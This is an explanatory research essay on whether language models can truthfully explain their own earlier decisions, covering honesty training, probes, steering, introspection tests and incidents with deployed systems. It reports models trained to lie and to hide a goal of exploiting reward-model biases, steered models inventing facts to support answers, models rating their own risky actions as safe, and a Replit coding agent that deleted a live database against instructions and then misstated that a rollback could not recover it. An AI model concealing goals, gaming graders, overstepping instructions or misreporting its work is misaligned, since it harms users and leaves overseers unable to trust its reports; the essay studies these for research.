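They then trained the models to be honest about unrelated matters. In one training example, a model plays a car mechanic who has been told to downplay dangerous faults. It tells a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether the advice was honest, the model admits that it minimized a serious problem.

Across the five settings, the models were honest an average of 27% of the time before this training and 52% afterwards. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised the average to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, helped much less, so the models hadn't merely forgotten how to lie. The honesty training contained no answers to the test questions, so it couldn't have taught the models the facts they had been misreporting. Most of the improvement must have come from the models being more willing to state what they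 already knew.

The models could also often recognize their own false statements. Wang and colleagues asked them to rate how likely a transcript was to contain one. Across random pairs of one false and one true transcript, the untrained models rated the false one higher about 82% of the time, and the best honesty methods raised this to 88%. The models did better when the prompt quoted the transcript than when the question came as a follow-up in the conversation.

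The results were weakest in the setting most like asking a model for its reasons. Researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. For example, these systems favored recipes with chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. The researchers had also trained the model to hide this goal and invent other reasons when someone asked about the chocolate. The model revealed its goal 36% of the time after honesty training, compared with 10% with honesty prompts alone.

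Some of its confessions were detailed, and one listed the chocolate along with several other biases. But Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well the model knows its own goal, so they can't say what the highest possible score would be. The other 64% of its replies may include concealment, ignorance or both. Asking several times helped. With an honesty prompt and four replies to each question, at least one reply was honest about as often as a single reply from their best method. Someone who doesn't already know the truth would still have to work out which of the four replies were honest.

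## What measurements inside the network show

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for direct evidence that its explanations draw on the computation that produced its answers. They can compare the activations behind an answer with the explanation, or change the activations and see whether the explanation changes too.

### Reading, tracing and adding

A probe is a simple formula for detecting one piece of information in the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a coding assistant is about to delete a file or keep it. They record the activations just before many such decisions and average them for each outcome. If each token's activations were two numbers instead of the usual thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) before "delete" and (1, 2) before "keep". The difference, (2, −1), is a direction that points from "keep" towards "delete".

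To score a new case, the researchers multiply its activations by this direction, number by number, and add the results. The average "delete" case scores 5 and the average "keep" case scores 0. A case with activations (4, 1) scores 7, so it looks like a "delete" case. If the scores predict decisions that the researchers didn't use to build the probe, the activations contain information about the decision, though the network may not use it.

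Tracing follows the computation from input to output. Researchers break activations into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They then work out which features strengthen or weaken which others. To check the result, they suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering or concept injection:

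new activations = old activations + α × direction

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that the activations already represented "rabbit" before Claude began the second line. When they removed that concept, the new line ended in "habit", and when they replaced it with "green", the line ended in "green".

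Steering is useful for studying a model's explanations because it can change the activations for an earlier part of a conversation without changing the text. If the model then explains itself differently, rereading the text can't account for the difference.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 in one word. Anthropic traced the computation and found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

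When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That method is taught in schools and gives 95, but it isn't what the trace showed. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same two routes.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own internal method of doing them. If so, when Claude is asked how it did a sum, it gives the explanation that someone would give after seeing only the question and the answer.

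This is a single example, and tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. But other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes a part of a network that splits a sum into smaller ones. For 6 + 8, it separately computes the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which together identify the answer.

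When generating later tokens, Claude can in principle use some of the activations from an earlier sum, but its explanation shows no sign that it did. The programmer has the most reason to doubt a model's explanation of how it did something when the model wrote no steps. If Claude had written out the column addition before answering, the programmer could at least compare those steps with its explanation.

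### Answers that come before the reasoning

Written steps can also be misleading. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily do in its head, and then multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The trace showed Claude working backwards from that answer. It divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's steps changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that Claude did use the square root of 64, as it had written.

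Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such foregone conclusions in five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Cox and colleagues built probes from 500 questions per task and tested them on 500 others. The probes used the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began reasoning.

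The table shows how well the probes predicted the final answer. A score of 1 means the probe always ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case, and guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show how much the reasoning helped one of the models.

| Task | Probe score across the five models | Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
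| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

On the first two tasks, the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning barely changed Gemma's accuracy. On logical deduction, the reasoning helped a lot and the probes were least accurate, so the models probably worked out much of the answer as they wrote.

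Even where the probes were nearly perfect, different reasoning could still change a model's answer. Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake. On the anachronism task, every model then changed more than half of its answers. Replacing the reasoning with three dots had much less effect, changing at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. So the models usually didn't need their reasoning to reach the answer.

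The researchers then steered the models towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering equally hard in a random direction, especially in the larger models. The researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, sort the resulting wrong answers by the reasoning that came with them.

Sometimes the steered model made up a fact to support the new answer. Asked about a sentence involving the footballer Lionel Messi, one model stated a true premise and answered correctly without steering. With steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and gave an answer that fit. In other cases, the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow from them. In a third group, the facts were false and the conclusion didn't follow even from those. Cases in this group became more common as the steering got stronger.

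The made-up facts are the more important result for someone who wants an explanation. The researchers had pushed the model towards an answer in a way that appeared nowhere in the text, and the model wrote an argument to support it, much as people in the choice-blindness study defended the face they had rejected. The answers that didn't follow from the model's argument are harder to interpret. Cox and colleagues steered the models throughout the reply, including at the final answer, so the steering may simply have forced a particular final word.

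*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in three model families. At the end of each option's text, the models internally represent how correct that option seems, and steering this judgement makes them write reasoning in favour of the chosen option. Such post-hoc reasoning was less common on multi-step maths questions, which fits the result for logical deduction.

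Neither experiment included a "why?" question after the answer. Current models may also behave differently. Cox and colleagues also tested a model trained to reason at length. Probes could partly predict its answers, but steering rarely changed them.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

People can write the beginning of a model's reply, or all of it, and let the conversation continue as if the model had written it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this technique to test whether Claude models can tell which words they meant to say.

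Claude reads a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and has to reply with the word it thinks of. The software inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. In the next turn, the user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

Claude could reach this answer in two ways. It could notice, as any reader could, that "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting. Or it could compare "bread" with its earlier activations, which contain signs of what it was about to say.

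To find out, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words to get a set that represented "bread". He reran the conversation and added this set to the activations for the sentence about the painting, which comes before the placed word. The text was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now said that it had meant to say "bread".

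Claude also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" conversation, it then seemed to notice that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it. In another conversation, the invented reason was more plausible, and Claude stated it confidently.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at various layers and strengths, and counted how often the model's answer described the placed word as unintended.

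| Concept added | Where | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Claude usually disowned the word |
| The placed word | The sentence, before the placed word | Claude disowned it less often |
| A random other word | The sentence, before the placed word | Didn't explain the drop |
| The placed word | The later question | No similar drop |

The drop was clearest when Lindsey added the concept at layers slightly over halfway through the network. He plots the rates but does not state them as numbers. Of the nine Claude models he tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

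The comparison between models uses each model's best combination of layer and strength. Choosing the best of many settings with only 50 pairs probably exaggerates the effect. Lindsey was more cautious in another respect, measuring the drop against whichever control (no concept or a random one) had the lower rate of disowning.

The result suggests that Claude consults its earlier internal states. The sentence, the placed word and the question were the same in every run, so someone reading the transcript would have no basis for changing the answer. Claude did change its answer, so the answer depended on activations from before the placed word, which were all that differed. The control with the later question also shows that "bread" has to be active before the word appears, and that having it active only when Claude answers isn't enough.

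It is still not certain what Claude was consulting. It may have checked "bread" against a stored prediction of its own next word, which would be something like an intention. Or the added concept may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word looked like a natural response. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the added concept hadn't replaced it, but a model could copy the sentence correctly and still treat it as related to bread. Claude would be using the earlier activations in either case, but only in the first would it have access to what it had been about to say.

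Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism, in which part of the network compares a word with what earlier activations had predicted. This check would help a model detect words that someone else inserted into its response, without requiring any general ability to observe its own thinking.

The check can also be wrong, since the steered Claude claimed to have meant a word that the software had supplied. Claude also invented its explanation of why it had thought of the word, even when its claim to have meant it depended on real internal states. In the case of the deleted file, the assistant might similarly be able to say with some accuracy whether it would have issued the delete command, but still make up the reason.

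### Repeating the work on open models

Anthropic first published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* online in 2025. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they can't change its activations, so they have turned to open-weight models. The follow-up studies described here concern another of Lindsey's tests, in which the user tells the model that researchers may have added a concept to its activations and asks whether it notices one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept. The 20% figure does not apply to the placed-word test, which is a separate experiment.

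The closest follow-up is the experiment on stored activations by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who stopped the steering before they asked about it. When they asked their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whether a concept had been added, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% when one had been and 0.2% when none had. When they first gave it a document explaining how a model might read its earlier activations, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

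The prompt's wording affected accuracy in ways that are hard to explain. The model was right 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing, when it was asked a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially noticeable and given meaningless filler text instead of the explanatory document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Some of the effect may come from the model becoming less certain of its answers. Adding a concept hardly changed its answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest shift for questions about added concepts was 39.1 points.

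*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that detection worked across diverse prompts, with moderate success and no false alarms. It was strongest when the model was in the assistant role it had learned in the later stages of training. Detection can also be trained, as in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), where a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name added concepts it hadn't met in training.

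These studies show fairly clearly that some models can detect a change to their activations, but it is less clear what the models are detecting. Singh and colleagues argue that a model may only be noticing that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no direct change to the activations. Four open-weight models often reported these cases as injections, even when instructed to distinguish them from injections.

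This objection is weaker against the placed-word test. Adding a random word to the activations is as unusual as adding the matching one, so a model that only noticed something odd should have responded to both in the same way. Singh and colleagues' second objection does apply. They want evidence that a model represents facts about its own states, such as "I was about to say bread", and doesn't merely react to those states. A simple program could correctly print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too high, without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. A check that compares a word with earlier activations might be equally simple.

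The philosophical question matters less to the programmer, who would be happy with a correct report even if a simple mechanism produced it. But such a mechanism may work for only one kind of question.

### Which internal contents a model can name

Noticing a concept and naming it seem to be partly separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify what. When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to choose common, concrete words such as "apple". A correct detection followed by a wrong name is another case of a report with one accurate part and one invented part.

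Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better results by giving Qwen a list of nine concepts to choose from. With the best prompt, Qwen identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lindsey likewise found that Opus 4.1 was best at recognizing abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

A model may also contain clear signs of an injection even when it denies noticing anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read off the answer Qwen would have given at each of its 64 layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. They found the same late drop in two larger models.

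All these tests use single concepts. The reason for a deletion is more complicated because it connects a cause with a decision. For example, the assistant deleted the file because an instruction limited the folder to ten files. A model that can report "bread" might not be able to report such a connection. Lindsey mentions that future experiments could test whole statements and preferences.

### What would prove that an explanation uses the real cause

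Eftekharizadeh studied a situation much closer to the programmer's. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a statement that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three models of the main analysis, the statement raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to complete a sentence, in a separate turn, explaining why they had chosen it. Three of the four models attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

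Those figures directly measure how seldom these models named a known cause when asked "why?" after the answer. They don't show whether the models used the cause without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the networks. He argues that the usual evidence from inside a network isn't enough, because each kind has another explanation that researchers need to rule out.

| Evidence | Other explanation | Control |
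|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the effect | Those parts matter for writing any fluent text | Try other parts that matter as much in general |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Copy activations from a run with a different hint |
| Researchers can find a direction that predicts the hint, and changing it affects the explanation | Any similar change would have this effect | Build a direction the same way after shuffling the labels that say which hint was present |

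The evidence for a real connection is whatever effect remains after subtracting the control:

specific effect = effect of the real change − effect of the control change

In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the hint very well. Changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction, which many researchers would have accepted as proof that the network used the hint. But changing a direction built from shuffled labels, which carried no information about the hint, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore came from disturbing the network in a way that didn't depend on the hint.

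The fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real change and the control change in that test differed in size, and changing the hint also changed whether it matched the model's answer. Either of these could have produced the result, so the question remained open.

Lindsey's random-word condition is the right kind of control because it disturbs the same place with different content. The placed-word test is therefore better evidence than most that a later answer depends on a particular earlier state. Eftekharizadeh's standard also requires checking that the two changes were of similar size, since a bigger change may have a bigger effect regardless of what it represents.

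For the deleted file, researchers could replace the stored activations of the old instruction (to keep the folder under ten files) with those of a different instruction, leaving the text unchanged. If the assistant then gave the different instruction as its reason for deleting the file, and unrelated changes of the same size had no such effect, its explanation would depend on the stored instruction.

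Even this wouldn't be quite enough, because the assistant might read the instruction and infer that it was probably the cause, as an outsider could. A stricter test would leave the instruction alone and change only the activations at the delete command, where the instruction influenced the decision. If the explanation changed accordingly, the assistant would be using information about the decision that an outsider couldn't get from the text.

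## Experiments that change who is asked: the same session or a fresh one

The simplest way to find out whom to ask would be to take a few hundred decisions with known causes, put the same "why?" question to the session that made each decision and to a fresh instance, and count how often each one names the cause. A literature search found no study that has done this. In the closest experiments, researchers asked for something other than an explanation, such as an answer, a review or a rating, so the results apply to explanations only by analogy.

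*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares same-session and fresh-context answers to factual questions. In one part, three models that had already answered some questions correctly had to answer them again from their own knowledge, either with the first exchange still in context or with no earlier conversation. Two models got everything right with their first answer in context and missed two questions each without it. The third got 32 of 46 right with its first answer in context and 41 of 46 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

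*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to explanations. The researchers used an investigating model to look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and trace its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the function's parameters were renamed from max and min, which suggest a range, to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour, with the prediction made as the next turn of the original conversation.

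The training helped a lot, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't covered. But when Karvonen and colleagues used another model as a control, they found no evidence of privileged access. Training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results.

### Reviewing work where it was made

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a coding assistant checks its own work better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors.

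Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that are real (precision) with the share of real errors found (recall). If a reviewer reports four problems and two of them are planted errors, precision is 50% and recall is 40%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 44%

| What the reviewer had in context | F1 |
|---|---|
| The finished piece only, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
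| The whole conversation that produced it | 27.1% |
| The original request and the finished piece, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed, based on the first of three runs, that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. When Song rechecked the records, Song found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were unedited model output. Without that run, the difference between 28.6% and 27.1% is not statistically significant. The fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same session held up.

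Language complicates even that result, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and both were scored against Korean descriptions of the errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that moving to a fresh session also hid the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. It also cites a later experiment by Song in which a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms.

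These studies support the advice that someone who wants a second review should get it in a new session. They don't show that a review in a new session is better than a single review in the original one.

### The same action in the model's own turn

A clearer effect appears when the text stays the same and only its position in the conversation changes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the action appeared in the user's message in a new context. Other times it appeared as the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in the same reply.

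For code, real software tests showed which patches worked. The table gives the probability that a GPT-5 patch that worked was rated higher than one that didn't (guessing would give 0.5).

| Where the code appeared | GPT-5 rating its own code | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code |
|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | |
| Rater's previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Rater's current turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

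GPT-5 mostly overrated code that didn't work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

Telling the model who wrote the code hardly changed its ratings. In a new context, ratings usually differed by no more than half a point between "rate your action" and "rate this action by another model". So the bias depends mainly on where the action appears in the conversation and whether the model really produced it. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own work in some way. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models can sometimes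 tell that they didn't write an earlier turn attributed to them.

The researchers created the previous-turn condition by inserting the finished code into a conversation as the assistant's turn. The model rating it was therefore effectively a fresh instance, but it was still biased, as one would expect from the architecture. Opening a new session removes the bias only if the old output moves out of the assistant's turn and into a document or user message.

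### Defending early mistakes

In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Ken Tsui later found that 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when someone else supplied them.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how much seeing its earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from a fictitious second model and chose again. Its first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one, and 13.1% when it could. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible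 answer to another model.

The same models gave too much weight to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should then fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The models departed from this rule because opposing advice influenced them much more than supporting advice did. So the same model can be too reluctant to change an answer it can see, yet too ready to change its answer when someone contradicts it.

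More recent work suggests that models fail to correct errors partly because of the role in which the error appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a false step such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they repeated the step word for word as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of the combinations, at least one outside role significantly raised how often the model openly rejected the false step, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93% when the step came from the user, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0% to 60%.

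Besides changing the role, the outside versions added a second copy of the step while the original stayed in the reasoning. The repetition alone might draw attention to the step. With one model, Chen and colleagues got part of the improvement by putting the copy inside brackets or tags that named no role, and the role label added the rest.

They counted only explicit corrections, and the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false step. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), in which the software swaps a word in the model's reply as the model writes it, therefore scores separately whether the model comments on the odd word and whether it still answers correctly. Likewise, a model may have in some sense detected an earlier mistake even if its explanation doesn't mention it.

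### Crediting the model with the wrong choice

*Aligning to Illusions*, a choice-blindness study of fifteen models, shows how far a user's account of the past can override the record. Each model picked the better reply in each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The experimenter then said something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B, and asked what made A stronger.

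Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. In a separate pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions. In an exchange where it went along with one, the model first criticized response A as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear. In the study's human version, 50 people failed to notice 91% of the swaps, but they could no longer see their original choice.

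The low rates depended partly on the models' own written reasons. When the first answer was only a letter, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly worse, one improved, and six still caught nearly every swap. The correct letter was in the context throughout, so the models that went along had the means to object. (The missing text here was the visible justification. The experimenters had removed hidden reasoning in all conditions.)

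Open pressure had a much stronger effect. In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable data, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. A model can change its mind without accepting a false history, but one that changes its mind this easily may also change its account of why it deleted a file.

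### What pushes the answer, and which way

In a real conversation, several of these influences act at once.

| Influence | Where it acts | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning is still in context | A continued session whose provider keeps it, or any reader who receives it | Towards the real reason, if the reasoning states it and the model will repeat it |
| The earlier answer is in view | Mostly when the model takes the answer to be its own | Towards defending the answer and repeating reasons already given |
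| The user makes an accusation | Any conversation | Towards the fault or motive the user names |
| The output sits in the assistant's turn | A continued session, or a fresh instance given the same turns | Towards milder judgements and fewer open corrections |

The coding agent raised a time limit because it suspected a bug in the retry code and didn't want to touch that code. Suppose the programmer asks, "You knew the retry code was broken and you hid it, didn't you?" The agent may say yes because its reasoning is still in context and it can read about the suspicion there, or because the reasoning is gone and it is going along with the programmer's suggestion. The programmer can't tell which from the answer. To check, the programmer could ask a second copy of the conversation, "You raised the limit because the server was slow, didn't you?" If the agent agrees with that too, neither reply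 is good evidence of why it raised the limit.

Goedecke makes a related argument in *Do not yell at the language model*, based on general knowledge of these systems and not on data. A model continues a conversation in a way that fits what came before, so repeated forced admissions make it more likely to keep writing like an incompetent assistant. If so, an accusation could affect every later answer in the session, including answers about other decisions.

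A fresh instance that sees only the new code avoids most of these pressures. It can notice that a longer time limit leaves the bug in place, because that can be judged from the code alone. The reason for the edit isn't in the code, so a fresh instance may be a better critic of the edit without knowing any more about why it was made. It knows less if the discarded conversation contained the reason.

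Being able to justify an output is also different from knowing where it came from. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* gave models a question with its correct answer and asked them to explain the answer. Their explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions they had answered correctly on their own. Showing them the supporting evidence helped a lot on one set of questions and less on another. A model reading a transcript has a harder task, because it must find the reasoning that was actually used, which may not appear in a reference solution written by someone else.

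Seeing inside the network doesn't necessarily help outsiders either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside model three kinds of tool for reading the target model's activations. None of them improved its predictions of which edits would change the target's behaviour, compared with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs often included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one had caused the other.

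Retained reasoning can't account for all of a model's advantage in explaining itself, though, because Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage even in Gemma 3, which doesn't reason before answering.

### The experiment that would settle it

The parts of a direct test already exist. Suppose researchers have a coding agent tidy folders, and in each task they plant three details that could lead it to delete a particular file: the file's name ends in "old", an early instruction limits the folder to ten files, and the file comes last in the listing. They rerun each task many times, removing each detail in turn. They keep a task only if removing one detail changes the deletion rate by at least 50 percentage points and removing either of the others changes it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues used these cut-offs for true and false claims.

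They continue until they have 300 cases, and each of the three details is the true cause in 100 of them. Any reader of the log can see all three details, so the test measures whether the reader can tell which one mattered. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The researchers then ask four respondents for the reason: the continued session, a resumed session with the old conversation reloaded as the model's own turns, a transcript reader, and a fresh instance that knows only that an assistant deleted a file and what the three candidates are. They do this with the original reasoning kept and with it removed. Another model of similar ability also reads the transcripts.

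All figures in the next table are invented. Each column shows the percentage of explanations that name the true cause under a different possible outcome.

| Who is asked | Original reasoning | Reasoning helps | Own turns help | Same model helps | Own turns hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued session | Kept | 81 | 67 | 66 | 40 |
| Continued session | Removed | 49 | 66 | 67 | 39 |
| Resumed session | Kept | 80 | 66 | 67 | 39 |
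| Resumed session | Removed | 50 | 66 | 65 | 40 |
| Transcript reader, same model | Kept | 80 | 51 | 67 | 56 |
| Transcript reader, same model | Removed | 50 | 50 | 66 | 55 |
| Transcript reader, another model | Kept | 79 | 50 | 51 | 55 |
| Transcript reader, another model | Removed | 48 | 51 | 50 | 54 |
| Fresh instance without the transcript | | 33 | 34 | 33 | 34 |

With 300 cases, chance alone can move each figure by about six points either way, so the small differences within a column mean nothing.

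In the column "Reasoning helps", everyone who has the reasoning does well and nobody else does, so the programmer should look for the saved reasoning, and it doesn't matter who reads it. "Same model helps" would mean that the model knows something about its own habits and can apply that knowledge equally well to a pasted log, so the programmer should ask the same model, in any session.

"Own turns help" would be the most surprising outcome and the best behavioural evidence for privileged access. It would mean that the model can identify causes without its old reasoning, but only when the conversation appears exactly as it did originally, so that the network rebuilds the same activations. "Own turns hurt" would mean that a transcript reader explains the action more accurately, because the model in the original position defends its action or repeats a respectable reason. If every row with a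 transcript came out near 50, it would mean that all the readers were making the same inferences from the text.

The continued session does not differ in any column from a resumed session with the same text. If it did, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the set-up, such as a missing instruction.

Real results could mix these patterns. Access to earlier activations might raise the continued session's score by ten points while pressure to defend the action lowers it by ten, so that it scores the same as the transcript reader. To separate the two effects, the researchers could ask both of them some questions neutrally and others with a false cause suggested, and see whether each one's answers change.

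Earlier studies suggest some precautions:

- The decisions should be the model's own, since Khullar and colleagues often found little bias towards actions that came from elsewhere.
- The planted causes should be harmless, so that embarrassment gives the model no reason to leave them out.
- Some deletions should come down to chance, as in the guessing games of *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A model that confidently names a cause for these is producing reasons whether or not one exists.
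- The questions should be of similar length. Lederman and Mahowald had found that models detected added concepts more often when asked about themselves than when asked about "another AI model", and took this as a sign of direct access. When they put the first-person question in an equally long, backward-looking prompt, the advantage disappeared.

Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, since Karvonen and colleagues estimate about one to two dollars for a complete investigation of one behaviour, though many cases would fail the selection rule.

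### Why agreement proves little

A programmer without such an experiment might ask twenty fresh instances why the assistant deleted "settings_old". If nineteen answer that it looked like an outdated copy, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all twenty have the same weights and the same log and will tend to make the same mistake.

What matters is whether the explanation would be less common if it were false:

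odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true / chance of hearing it if false)

Suppose readers of this log would blame the file's name 95% of the time, whether the name or the ten-file limit was the real cause. The fraction is then 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, and the programmer should be no more confident than before. Asking another hundred times would measure the 95% more precisely without changing the fraction.

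Lee's data on the three exam answers include an example of consistent error. In 42 separate sessions without any hint about the source, DeepSeek V4 credited the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old 25 times, to the 45-year-old 13 times, and to the right person 4 times. A majority vote would have picked the wrong writer. The model was judging other people's text, but a model that explains past reasoning from a log is making the same sort of judgement.

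Repeating the question within one session is worse, because the model can match its second answer to its first. A different model has different weights, but it reads the same log and probably learned from much of the same human writing about why programmers delete files.

The programmer learns more when the instances disagree. If twenty instances reading the same log give five incompatible reasons, most of those reasons must be wrong, and the log probably doesn't contain enough information to identify the right one. The programmer can still use the five reasons as a list of possible causes to test by rerunning the task.

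## What happened when people questioned deployed systems

When a deployed system misbehaves, nobody has planted the cause, so people can check the system's explanation only against surviving records or by experimenting.

### Replit, Grok and o3

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which sells AI tools for writing and running software. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. In the same session, it told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, couldn't bring the data back. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

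Even a perfect record of the session wouldn't have shown whether a backup existed, because that is a fact about Replit's systems. The agent also said that it had panicked, which Lemkin couldn't check by trying a rollback. Its mistake about the backup doesn't prove that this claim was false. But people who delete something important often say they panicked, so the explanation could have been a guess.

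In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users' posts there. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened. It attributed the suspension to its posts about Gaza in some replies and to a technical fault in others. Musk called the suspension a dumb error and said that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

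Grok was explaining a decision it hadn't made. The suspension happened outside its conversations, so it had no earlier computation to reconstruct. Each user was in effect asking a fresh instance, which could see the question, the surrounding posts and perhaps other people's guesses. The users had no record of the decision either, and could tell that Grok was guessing only by comparing its replies.

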